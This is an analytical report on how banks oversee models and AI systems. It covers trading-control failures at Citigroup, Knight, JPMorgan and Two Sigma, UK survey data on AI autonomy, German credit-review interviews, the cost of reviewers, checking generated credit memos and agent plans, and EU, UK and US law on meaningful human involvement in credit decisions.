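A copied forecast is hard to catch because it can still be accurate. Suppose a fund averages the forecasts of five equally accurate models, giving each equal weight. If their errors are unrelated and each has an error variance of 1, the average has an error variance of 0.20. If one model secretly copies another, the fund has only four independent forecasts, and the error variance of the average rises by 40%, to 0.28. A reviewer who tests each model separately will find nothing wrong, so the fund has to compare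 the models with one another to detect the copying.

The SEC says the changes led Two Sigma to trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended, and cost certain clients at least $165 million. The firm repaid them. In a separate settlement with the SEC, it agreed to pay $90 million in penalties for its own failures. Some employees had recognised weaknesses in the firm's models by March 2019, more than two and a half years before the first alleged change, but the firm did not address those weaknesses until August 2023. It also lacked adequate written procedures for them and did not properly supervise the modeller.

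Validating a model before launch doesn't protect against later changes that nobody reports. A firm can guard against these by storing the approved version of each model where its author can't edit it, and having software compare the live version with the approved one every night. The comparison would flag a change whether the person who made it was dishonest or just careless.

Changes made in good faith can also weaken a control. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, Citigroup staff loosened a control that suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by 5%, raising the threshold to 15%. As can happen with an overlay that has no end date, nobody reviewed the new figure until after the mistaken sale in 2022. The FCA found that the original setting would have suspended more of the orders. In another Citigroup system, traders changed a limit on order size 985 times between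 January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval.

### Faults in the model and faults in the check

| Incident | What went wrong first | Why nobody stopped it sooner | Duration | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup, 2022 | Trader's typing mistake | Too many warnings, a misleading figure and filtered alerts | 14 minutes | $48 million |
| Knight, 2012 | Old code left on one server | Unread emails and no rule for disconnecting | 45 minutes | Over $460 million |
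| JPMorgan, 2012 | Risky positions and a faulty risk model | Reviewers without enough authority, and an interest in a low figure | Months | Nearly $6 billion |
| Two Sigma, 2021–23 | Modeller's alleged changes | No effective control over changes, and a reward for the wrong result | 21 months | At least $165 million |

At Knight and JPMorgan, the software calculated wrongly because someone had made a mistake earlier. Citigroup's order software also displayed a wrong value, but the sale began with the trader's typing mistake, and the trading algorithm executed the order as entered. At Two Sigma, the person who knew the models best was allegedly at fault. A firm that thinks of its experts only as protection against the model will overlook its need for protection against the experts' own mistakes and bad incentives.

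The causes also need different remedies. A hard limit would have worked at Citigroup and Knight, where the positions were far too large. It would not have helped at JPMorgan, which already had a limit, because the faulty model understated VaR and brought the office back under it. Independent reviewers with the power to block a model would have been more useful there, but they could not have acted within the first second of the Knight incident.

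All four firms had some earlier warning. JPMorgan's reviewers had criticised the spreadsheet, and Two Sigma's employees knew of weaknesses in the models. Citigroup's internal auditors and the PRA had repeatedly criticised its trading controls. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data in the live market, and had then fixed little beyond that fault. Giving the people who found problems a way to force a repair might therefore have helped more than adding another person to look for them.

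This looks easier in hindsight than it was, because a large bank has many open criticisms from its auditors at any time and most never lead to a loss. The PRA acknowledges that by May 2022 Citigroup had dealt with a significant majority of the issues in the audit and compliance reports.

### The catches that nobody publishes

If the Citigroup trader had clicked "Cancel all" at 08:56, the mistake would have cost nothing and the regulators would have had no reason to write about it. Firms rarely announce that an employee stopped a bad order or sent back a faulty model. The public record therefore consists mostly of failures and can't be used to estimate how often human checks fail.

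Suppose reviewers at one bank catch 990 of 1,000 dangerous errors, while reviewers at another catch 10 of 20. The first group misses 1% of the errors and the second misses half, but each bank has ten losses for a regulator to describe. An outsider who counts incidents would therefore think the two groups equally good at catching errors.

A bank could calculate how often its human checks fail if it also recorded the errors people caught, with the time, the size of the error and what made the person notice. That rate would still leave out errors that neither a person nor a loss ever revealed. The bank could estimate these by putting known errors into a test version of the system, for example by adding old loan files with known errors to an officer's queue.

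The four incidents also predate AI agents that can place orders. Three of them involved conventional software or a spreadsheet, so they are poor evidence of how often a current system would make a mistake, but better evidence of how the people overseeing it would behave. An agent that asks a trader to approve hundreds of actions in one box would repeat the problem with Citigroup's pop-up, however good its forecasts were.

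## Surveys and interviews on how banks carry out human review

Most human reviews end in an ordinary approval or refusal that nobody outside the bank hears about, so the public evidence on them comes mainly from surveys of firms and interviews with their staff. Firms can report whether they keep a person involved, and reviewers can describe what they do, but neither source measures whether human review improves decisions.

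### How much firms let AI decide

The Bank of England and the FCA have run four surveys of AI in British finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers the third, to which 118 firms responded, including 50 UK banks. The firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Of those uses, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system made a range of decisions by itself but left critical or ambiguous ones to human oversight. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

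This 2% is a share of uses, not of decisions. Suppose a bank has 50 uses of AI. In 49 of them, people make the decisions, about 1,000 a day in total. In the other, the AI allows or blocks a million card payments a day by itself. That fully autonomous use is 2% of the bank's uses but accounts for 99.9% of the decisions.

The fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out in October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that 196 firms responded but that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 that completed the full questionnaire.

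| | 2024 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Foundation models (2024) or generative AI (2026) | 17% of uses | 56% of systems |
| Supplied by third parties | 33% of uses | 39% of systems |
| Fully autonomous (2024) or agents with broad autonomy (2026) | 2% of uses | 2% of firms |

The 2% figures measure different things, so they can't show whether autonomy has grown. The 2026 figure is a share of the firms that completed the questionnaire. It represents about two firms, and each could have one such agent or fifty. Legal 500 also warns that the questions and the mix of respondents changed.

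In the 2026 survey, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), most of these agents recommend an action, and a person decides whether to carry it out. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments.

凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. Conventional algorithms have placed orders for years without a person approving each one, so "AI" here presumably means newer systems. A firm's survey answers about how much autonomy it gives AI therefore depend partly on which of its programs it counts as AI.

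Many of the uses in these figures also have little to do with lending or trading. Operations and IT accounted for about 31% of deployments in the 2026 survey. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* describes a separate survey in which most uses were back-office functions such as software engineering, so the human reviewer may often be a programmer checking generated code.

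### How well firms know their own systems

In 2024, 46% of the firms that used or planned to use AI said they only partly understood it, while 34% said they understood it completely. Firms' understanding was partial mainly because they knew less about models they had bought than about those they had built.

The gap was still wide in 2026, when 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed themselves but only 24% did so for third-party systems, according to Lewis Silkin. Third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated as most important. A credit officer who doubts a third-party system's output may therefore find that nobody at her bank can explain it.

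In 2024, 81% of firms using AI had some method for explaining their models, and 64% used Shapley values, the technique behind SHAP. In the fraud experiments, SHAP did not help analysts make better decisions. But many firms may use it to test models rather than to guide reviewers, so the survey doesn't show that reviewers rely on it.

In these surveys, firms describe their own controls to the authorities that supervise them. Participation in 2026 was voluntary, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes, so firms with weak controls may not have taken part. Self-reporting to supervisors and voluntary participation both probably make human oversight look stronger than it is.

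In the 2026 survey, 94% of respondents said they had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. However, National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA found, in its work with firms, that some had deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. Staff at these firms had no clear route for challenging a decision when risks emerged.

### Inside German consumer lending

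Interviews can show in more detail what reviewers do. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, studied German consumer loans of up to about €1 million. This research is the source of the traffic-light system that HIIG describes, in which risk analysts decide the yellow cases.

The researchers began with published work, then held a discussion with 13 experts from banks, credit bureaus, research and consumer groups. Next they interviewed 19 people in 13 sessions. Ten worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management to IT. The other nine included debt counsellors and representatives of the financial supervisor and Schufa, Germany's main credit bureau. After each stage, the researchers revised a map of the people and systems that influence a loan decision.

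The map showed many people in the loop. Managers set the rules, IT staff program them, and Schufa supplies a score. Front-desk staff help applicants enter their details, and risk analysts review doubtful cases. One credit-risk expert insisted that "people make the decisions". This is true of the yellow cases, but for the green and red ones, people mostly decided earlier, when they wrote the rules.

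Front-desk staff normally follow the system's green or red light, but some described ways around it. One arranged a mortgage for parents on parental leave after a colleague suggested processing it by hand. Another described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment would easily cover those months, but the system recorded only that he had no income. As in Meehl's broken-leg example, staff in both cases knew a relevant fact that the system did not take into account.

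Online applicants may not get this help. One banking expert complained that the forms have no free-text field for explaining an unusual situation. The applicant then has to work out how to fit her circumstances into the form's boxes, and a poor choice can lead to a refusal that no analyst sees.

Discretion can also hurt applicants. One adviser described colleagues who turn down a sound business because another firm in its sector once defaulted. The study did not follow the loans, so it can't show whether the exceptions staff made were good. Staff also have a reason to remember the cases where their judgement seemed essential.

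### What shapes a reviewer's influence

Züger and colleagues identified seven factors that affect how front-desk staff and risk analysts make decisions.

| Factor | Possible effect on the decision |
|---|---|
| Contact with the applicant | Front-desk staff can prevent input errors and notice unusual cases |
| Freedom to decide | An analyst may reassess the whole case or largely follow the system |
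| Understanding of the system | Staff who know its limits can better judge when to question it |
| Incentives | Rewards for loan volume encourage risk, and rewards for accuracy encourage caution |
| Treatment of errors | Staff who fear blame may avoid departing from the recommendation |
| Experience | Analysts work faster but may apply old patterns without thinking |
| View of their own job | Staff who consider the system more objective may override it less often |

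Another seven factors concern the technology, including the quality of the data, whether the screen can represent unusual circumstances, and whether the bank records and corrects the system's errors. The study does not measure how much any of the 14 factors matters. Incentives have the best support from other research, which comes from Cole and colleagues' experiment with Indian loan officers.

The reviewers had more information about the applicant than about the system. Front-desk staff could see credit scores and other relevant data, and analysts could consider additional criteria. But according to HIIG, no person or institution had a complete overview of the process. Some employees who worked closely with the system called it AI, while managers explained that it used fixed rules.

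The misunderstanding matters because analysts need to question the two kinds of system differently. If a fixed rule turned the bakery's application red, an analyst can ask which rule it was and whether it makes sense for a bakery. If she wrongly thinks the system has learned from millions of loans, she may defer to a manager's rule of thumb. HIIG warns that staff who understand a system poorly may accept its recommendations uncritically or question them too much.

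### How many reviewers a bank needs

Suppose a bank's fraud model raises 5,000 alerts a day, and a proper check takes six minutes. The checks take 500 hours a day, so the bank needs about 71 reviewers who each spend seven hours a day on alerts. If it has only six reviewers, they can spend about 30 seconds on each alert.

The bank could instead have the six reviewers check 420 alerts properly and let the model decide the other 4,580. This would cost the same and, if the bank chose the 420 well, would probably catch more fraud. But a survey might record the 30-second checks as having a human in the loop for every alert, and this arrangement as mostly automated.

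Even 71 reviewers may not be enough if the alerts arrive unevenly. If 2,000 come in between nine and eleven in the morning and the bank can't delay the payments, it needs 100 reviewers for those two hours.

The bank also has to decide which checks are worth paying for. If a reviewer costs $420 a day and checks 70 alerts, each check costs $6. Suppose she catches nine frauds in ten, the average fraud costs the bank $1,000, and the bank would otherwise let the payment through. Checking a fraudulent payment then saves $900 on average, so a check pays for itself if the chance of fraud is above 6/900, or about 0.7%.

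An AI agent can increase human review's share of the cost of investigating an alert. Suppose an agent investigates each alert for $0.50 and a reviewer still spends six minutes, or $6 of her time, checking its work. Her time then accounts for 92% of the $6.50 total, so halving the agent's price saves the bank 4%, while halving her time saves 46%. Even if she checks only one alert in five, her time makes up 71% of the average cost. A manager who has to cut costs will be tempted to cut the reviewer's time first. *Agents of Change* (2026), a report from the technology trade body techUK, lists human oversight at scale among the problems firms are trying to solve.

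### Reading a generated credit memo

A probability of default (PD) is a single number that a credit officer can compare with her own estimate. A credit memo, which sets out the case for or against a loan, may contain dozens of claims. If a language model drafts the memo, the officer has to check those claims as well as the conclusion.

Suppose a memo about the bakery contains 40 factual claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so about one memo in three contains at least one error. If there is one error and the officer checks ten claims at random, she has a one in four chance of finding it. She would do better to check the claims that matter most to the decision, such as the bakery's turnover.

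Checking the memo's claims won't reveal what it leaves out. The memo might correctly say that the bakery's hospital contract runs until 2029 but omit that the hospital can cancel with 90 days' notice. The officer would have to read the contract to find this out, and reading the original documents takes up much of the time the memo was meant to save.

If the reviewer reads only the memo, she considers only the facts the model selected. Her errors will then tend to match the model's, so her opinion adds less. She could keep some independence by reading the accounts and noting her main concerns before opening the memo, much as Green and Chen's most accurate participants judged each borrower before seeing a model's estimate.

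### Approving what an agent does

With an agent, the reviewer's approval can come too late. Suppose the bakery's owner emails the bank asking for a three-month break from payments. An agent changes the repayment schedule, marks the loan as riskier and drafts a reply for an officer to approve. By the time the officer sees the draft, the new risk rating may have led another system to cut the bakery's overdraft. The officer should see and approve the whole plan before the agent takes the first step that is hard to undo.

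Approving every step separately would take too long. If the bank receives 200 such requests a day and each involves ten steps, one officer would have less than 13 seconds per step in a seven-hour day. Approving each plan as a whole would give her about two minutes per request, but she could miss a bad step among the good ones, just as the Citigroup trader missed the important warning.

Banks and insurers raised this problem at three meetings the Bank of England hosted in late 2025. According to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants said that the rise of agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted risk management to put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems can do. Firms would save money if supervisors accepted fewer individual approvals, so they are not neutral, but the arithmetic supports their concern.

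The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that an industry working group similarly proposed predefined circuit breakers for some higher-risk uses. For example, a bank could stop its agent automatically after it changes 50 repayment schedules in an hour. An expert would set this limit in advance, as a trader does for an algorithm.

A limit on volume won't catch a bad decision about one bakery, so the bank would also need to check a sample of the agent's work. If 5% of the agent's decisions are wrong and an officer properly checks 20 random cases a day, she has a 64% chance of seeing at least one error on the first day and more than a 99% chance within five days. That is quick enough to find a recurring fault, but over those five days the agent will have made about 50 wrong decisions, and the officer will have seen only about five.

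## What a human signature establishes in law

An officer who checks 20 of an agent's 200 daily decisions may find a recurring fault, but no person has reviewed the other 180 customers' cases. Under European and British data-protection law, an applicant's rights depend on whether a person took a real part in deciding her own case.

An officer's signature on a refusal shows who made the decision, or at least who approved it. It can also change, and sometimes reduce, the bank's obligations to the applicant. Whether it makes the refusal easier to explain depends on what else is in the file.

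### When a score is already the decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so it would cover the bakery's owner if she ran the business in her own name.

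In a case about Schufa, the German credit bureau, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for banks to avoid the restriction by having an employee sign each refusal. According to the court's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from Schufa. Schufa disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

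A German court found that banks almost always refused consumer loans when the applicant's credit score was too low. The CJEU ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An employee's signature on the refusal therefore doesn't by itself take the score outside the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions.

Under Schufa's argument, the woman might not have been able to get an explanation from anyone. Schufa would not have owed her one because it had made no decision, and the bank generally would not have had the information to provide one.

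The GDPR allows automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether German law authorised Schufa's scoring.

The Court did not say how much reliance counts as drawing strongly on a score. Suppose 1,000 applicants have scores below a bank's threshold and its officers approve ten of them. The officers may be copying the score, or they may have investigated every case and found that the score was nearly always right. Counting how many of the bureau's mistakes the officers catch would help distinguish the two.

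### The right to an explanation

The Court ruled in February 2025 on what an explanation must contain. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

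The Court held that the company had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Sending her an algorithm would not be enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a company could tell the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

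Suppose a model gives a sole trader a PD of 7%, above the bank's 6% cut-off. The bank reruns the model and finds that with $15,000 less debt her PD would be 5.8%. Telling her this is more useful than telling her that her debts counted against her, but it would mislead her if an officer would have refused the loan even at 5.8%.

A company can't refuse an explanation merely by claiming a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to a court or the data-protection authority, which weighs the applicant's interests against the company's.

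The GDPR gives applicants the right to have a model explained when the decision is automated. If an officer genuinely reviews an application and refuses it, the applicant may lose that right, even though the model's estimated probability of default influenced the officer.

The applicant can still ask for her personal data. In 2017 the Court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, so the applicant could probably obtain the officer's notes about her, if the officer wrote any.

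### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. A credit-scoring system that profiles people remains high-risk even if an officer makes the final decision. The EU has postponed the main duties for such systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or override it, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system, such as a bank, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

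Officers might still copy the score even if a provider displayed a warning about automation bias on every screen. Like the OCC's framework, Article 14 sets no minimum number of errors that an overseer must catch.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could cover an officer's refusal and close much of the gap in the GDPR. But it may not help applicants at the German banks that HIIG studied, because software that only applies rules written by people generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI.

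### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain has replaced its version of the GDPR restriction. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* dates the change to 5 February 2026.

A British lender can now usually automate a refusal if it tells the applicant about the decision and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules remain stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health.

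The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether a human's involvement qualifies must consider how far the decision depended on profiling. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, gives more detail in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026). It says the reviewer should understand the system, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the decision before it takes effect. It also says the organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

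The ICO expects this for every decision, so occasional spot checks don't count. Under this approach, the 180 unchecked decisions would be solely automated if they were significant for the customers. Designing the model doesn't count either, so an expert's constraints or priors can improve a decision without making a person "involved" in it.

According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO also wanted reviewers to have information that the system does not consider, because it thought they would otherwise tend to rely on the system's output. The draft's criteria don't include this, so an officer could apparently satisfy them by carefully rereading the accounts the model had already used.

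Early evidence on compliance is discouraging. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers and found that many who automate recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. A lender could easily make the same mistake if an officer signs every refusal.

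As with the OCC's tiers, lenders have an incentive to overstate their officers' role, because the four safeguards do not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement. An applicant whose officer spent 20 seconds on her file could therefore have fewer rights in practice than one whose bank admitted the decision was automated.

Since 2016, British law has made named executives responsible for particular parts of a bank's business under the senior managers regime. Regulators can penalise an executive if the bank breaks a rule in her area and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

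In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a failed computer migration in 2018. It found that he had not made sure the bank got enough assurance that its supplier was ready. The case shows that a manager can be accountable for a system without handling individual customers' cases, though it did not involve AI or loan decisions. This kind of accountability would not help a borrower find out why a bank refused her a loan.

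### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The US has no general federal restriction on automated credit decisions, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. This applies whether a person or a model made the decision. It also covers business loans, with slightly different procedures. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low or that she did not meet its internal standards.

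The official commentary on Regulation B explains where the reasons must come from when a lender uses both a score and a person.

| What happened | Source of the reasons |
|---|---|
| The score led to the refusal | Factors in the scoring system |
| The application passed the score, but an officer refused it | Factors the officer reviewed |
| The score was in a middle band, and an officer then refused the application | Both the scoring system and the officer's review |

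A high-side override therefore changes the reasons the lender must give the applicant. If the lender approves everyone with a probability of default (PD) below 6% unless an officer objects, and an officer refuses an applicant at 5%, the reasons must come from her review. If the lender instead treats every PD from 4% to 8% as undecided, the reasons for refusing the same applicant must come from both the model's score and the officer's review.

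An officer's reasons must also relate to what she reviewed in the applicant's record. This requirement helps prevent decisions based on gut feeling, because an officer who can't name a specific factor has nothing lawful to put in the notice. But it works only if she reports her reasons accurately.

A low-side override usually produces no notice because the bank approves the loan, so the bank's own policy has to require the officer to record why she departed from the model.

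### Earnest's missing reasons

A settlement with the US student lender Earnest shows how refusal notices can go wrong. In July 2025, the company agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The office set out its allegations in its *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denies them, and no court tested them because the case settled.

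Earnest's written policies required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions to a model's recommendation, but until 2018 individual underwriters could override the model on both approval and price. They had no written policy on how to make exceptions and no standard way to record them. They had a five-page list of factors to consider, but no instructions on how to weigh them.

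An underwriter could, for example, offer a discount to an applicant who works at a top law firm. Some applicants in similar financial circumstances allegedly got different outcomes.

The models also contained human judgement. People had chosen the variables and weights for Earnest's early refinancing model. Until September 2017, one variable was the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college. The Attorney General alleges that this variable was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones. She also alleges that Earnest designed a later model at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions. If so, the effects of the underwriters' discretion could have continued after the overrides stopped.

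Employees chose one to three reasons for each refusal notice from a drop-down menu that lacked some of the factors that had led to refusals. If the real reason was missing, they chose another one. In other cases, software meant to generate the reasons failed to produce a specific one, and an employee had to infer the model's reason for refusing the applicant without being able to see it.

These employees added a human step without making the decision more transparent. An applicant who received a substitute reason might have spent a year fixing the wrong problem.

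The allegations about the model are also more precise than those about the overrides. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office could name the variable, the date Earnest stopped using it and the groups it affected. Its allegations about the overrides relied partly on internal messages in which underwriters discussed their uncertainty and biases. Those messages are revealing, but they can't replace a record of each decision.

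Under the settlement, Earnest must document every decision in which an underwriter uses judgement and keep the record for at least four years. It must also control overrides, check them every year for compliance with fair-lending law, and have methods for checking that each reason on every refusal notice is accurate. The settlement covered other conduct too, including automatically refusing applicants without a green card, so the $2.5 million is not a measure of the harm from overrides.

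### False reassurance and misplaced blame

In a 2022 article, Ben Green, who ran the loan experiments with Chen, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. The policies can then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can point to the person in the loop when critics question the algorithm. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting the algorithm.

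A bank could offer the same false reassurance by defending a biased model by saying that an officer reviews every refusal. This defence would be weak, because professionals in the European Commission's experiment were as likely to follow a biased system as a fair one. But Green's argument applies less to an officer who brings new information, as the trade suppliers with private knowledge of their customers apparently did.

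In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

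A fraud reviewer with 30 seconds per alert is in a similar position. If she clears a fraudulent payment, the log contains her name, but probably not that of the manager who decided to employ six reviewers when the work required 71.

An investigator can question a named person in a way that nobody can question a model, and this is the reply to both critics. He can ask an officer what she knew, whom she consulted and what would have changed her mind. The officer can also reconsider the case if the bakery's owner shows her that a fact was wrong, even if the bank's software has no field for the correction.

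A model has a different advantage, because a validator can change one input and rerun it to see what happens. Nobody can rerun an officer's decision, and her honest account of it may be wrong. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice.

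Officers also forget individual decisions. An officer who reviews 25 files a day, 220 days a year, handles 5,500 files and is unlikely to remember one refusal well enough to explain it 12 months later. Questioning her is therefore useful mainly if she recorded her reasons at the time. Even then, her explanation is better evidence if it refers to a document that someone else can check.

### Two files for one refusal

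Suppose the bakery's bank treats PDs between 4% and 8% as undecided, so the bakery's application, with a PD of 5%, goes to an officer. She calls the landlord and learns that the lease on the existing shop ends in eight months and he has not agreed to renew it. The owner needs that shop's profits to repay the $80,000, so the officer refuses the loan.

In the first version of the file, she records only the PD, her name, the time and "insufficient cash flow", the closest reason in the menu. The owner can see who is responsible for the refusal but not what to change, and might improve cash flow, apply again and be refused again because of the lease. The human step has made the decision less transparent than a purely automated one, which the bank could at least reproduce.

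The second version contains enough for other people to check the decision.

| Entry | Example | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, inputs and result | PD of 5%, with the accounts used | A validator can rerun the model |
| Reason for human review | PD between 4% and 8% | An auditor can check that the bank applied its rule |
| Officer's estimate before seeing the PD | 11% | The bank can compare her estimates with the model's |
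| New fact and its source | Landlord's email about the lease | The owner can correct or dispute it |
| What would change the decision | A signed five-year lease | The owner knows what to provide |
| Time spent and authority | 40 minutes; may approve loans up to $100,000 | An examiner can judge whether the review was real |
| Reasons sent to the owner | Short lease and high existing debts | A checker can compare the notice with the file |

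The human step adds transparency here because the lease was not among the model's inputs, so no explanation of the model could have revealed it. If the owner renews the lease, she can send the bank a copy and ask the officer to reconsider.

The file also lets an auditor test the officer's reasoning. With the weights from the first forecasting example, her 11% and the model's 5% combine to about 6.6%, above the 6% cut-off. The landlord's email may justify giving her estimate more weight, but the refusal doesn't depend on that.

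If the officer had only reread the accounts and decided that the debts were too high, her signature would show who disagreed with the model. But the bank would still need to ask why she reached a different conclusion from the same figures.

The second file also partly addresses Elish's concern. If it showed that the officer had spent 90 seconds on the case because she had 280 files that day, an investigator would have reason to question the manager who set her workload.

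Green's concern is harder to answer with a single file. The officer might demand a five-year lease from women but accept three years from men, and nothing in the bakery's file would show it. The bank would have to compare many files, which is practical only if officers record the same information in each one.

If an officer reviews 25 files a day and takes ten minutes to complete each record, she spends more than four hours a day on records. If the software fills in the model's details and her own entries take only three minutes per file, the total falls to 75 minutes. A bank that can't spare that much time could send fewer cases to officers and give the other applicants the model's reasons.
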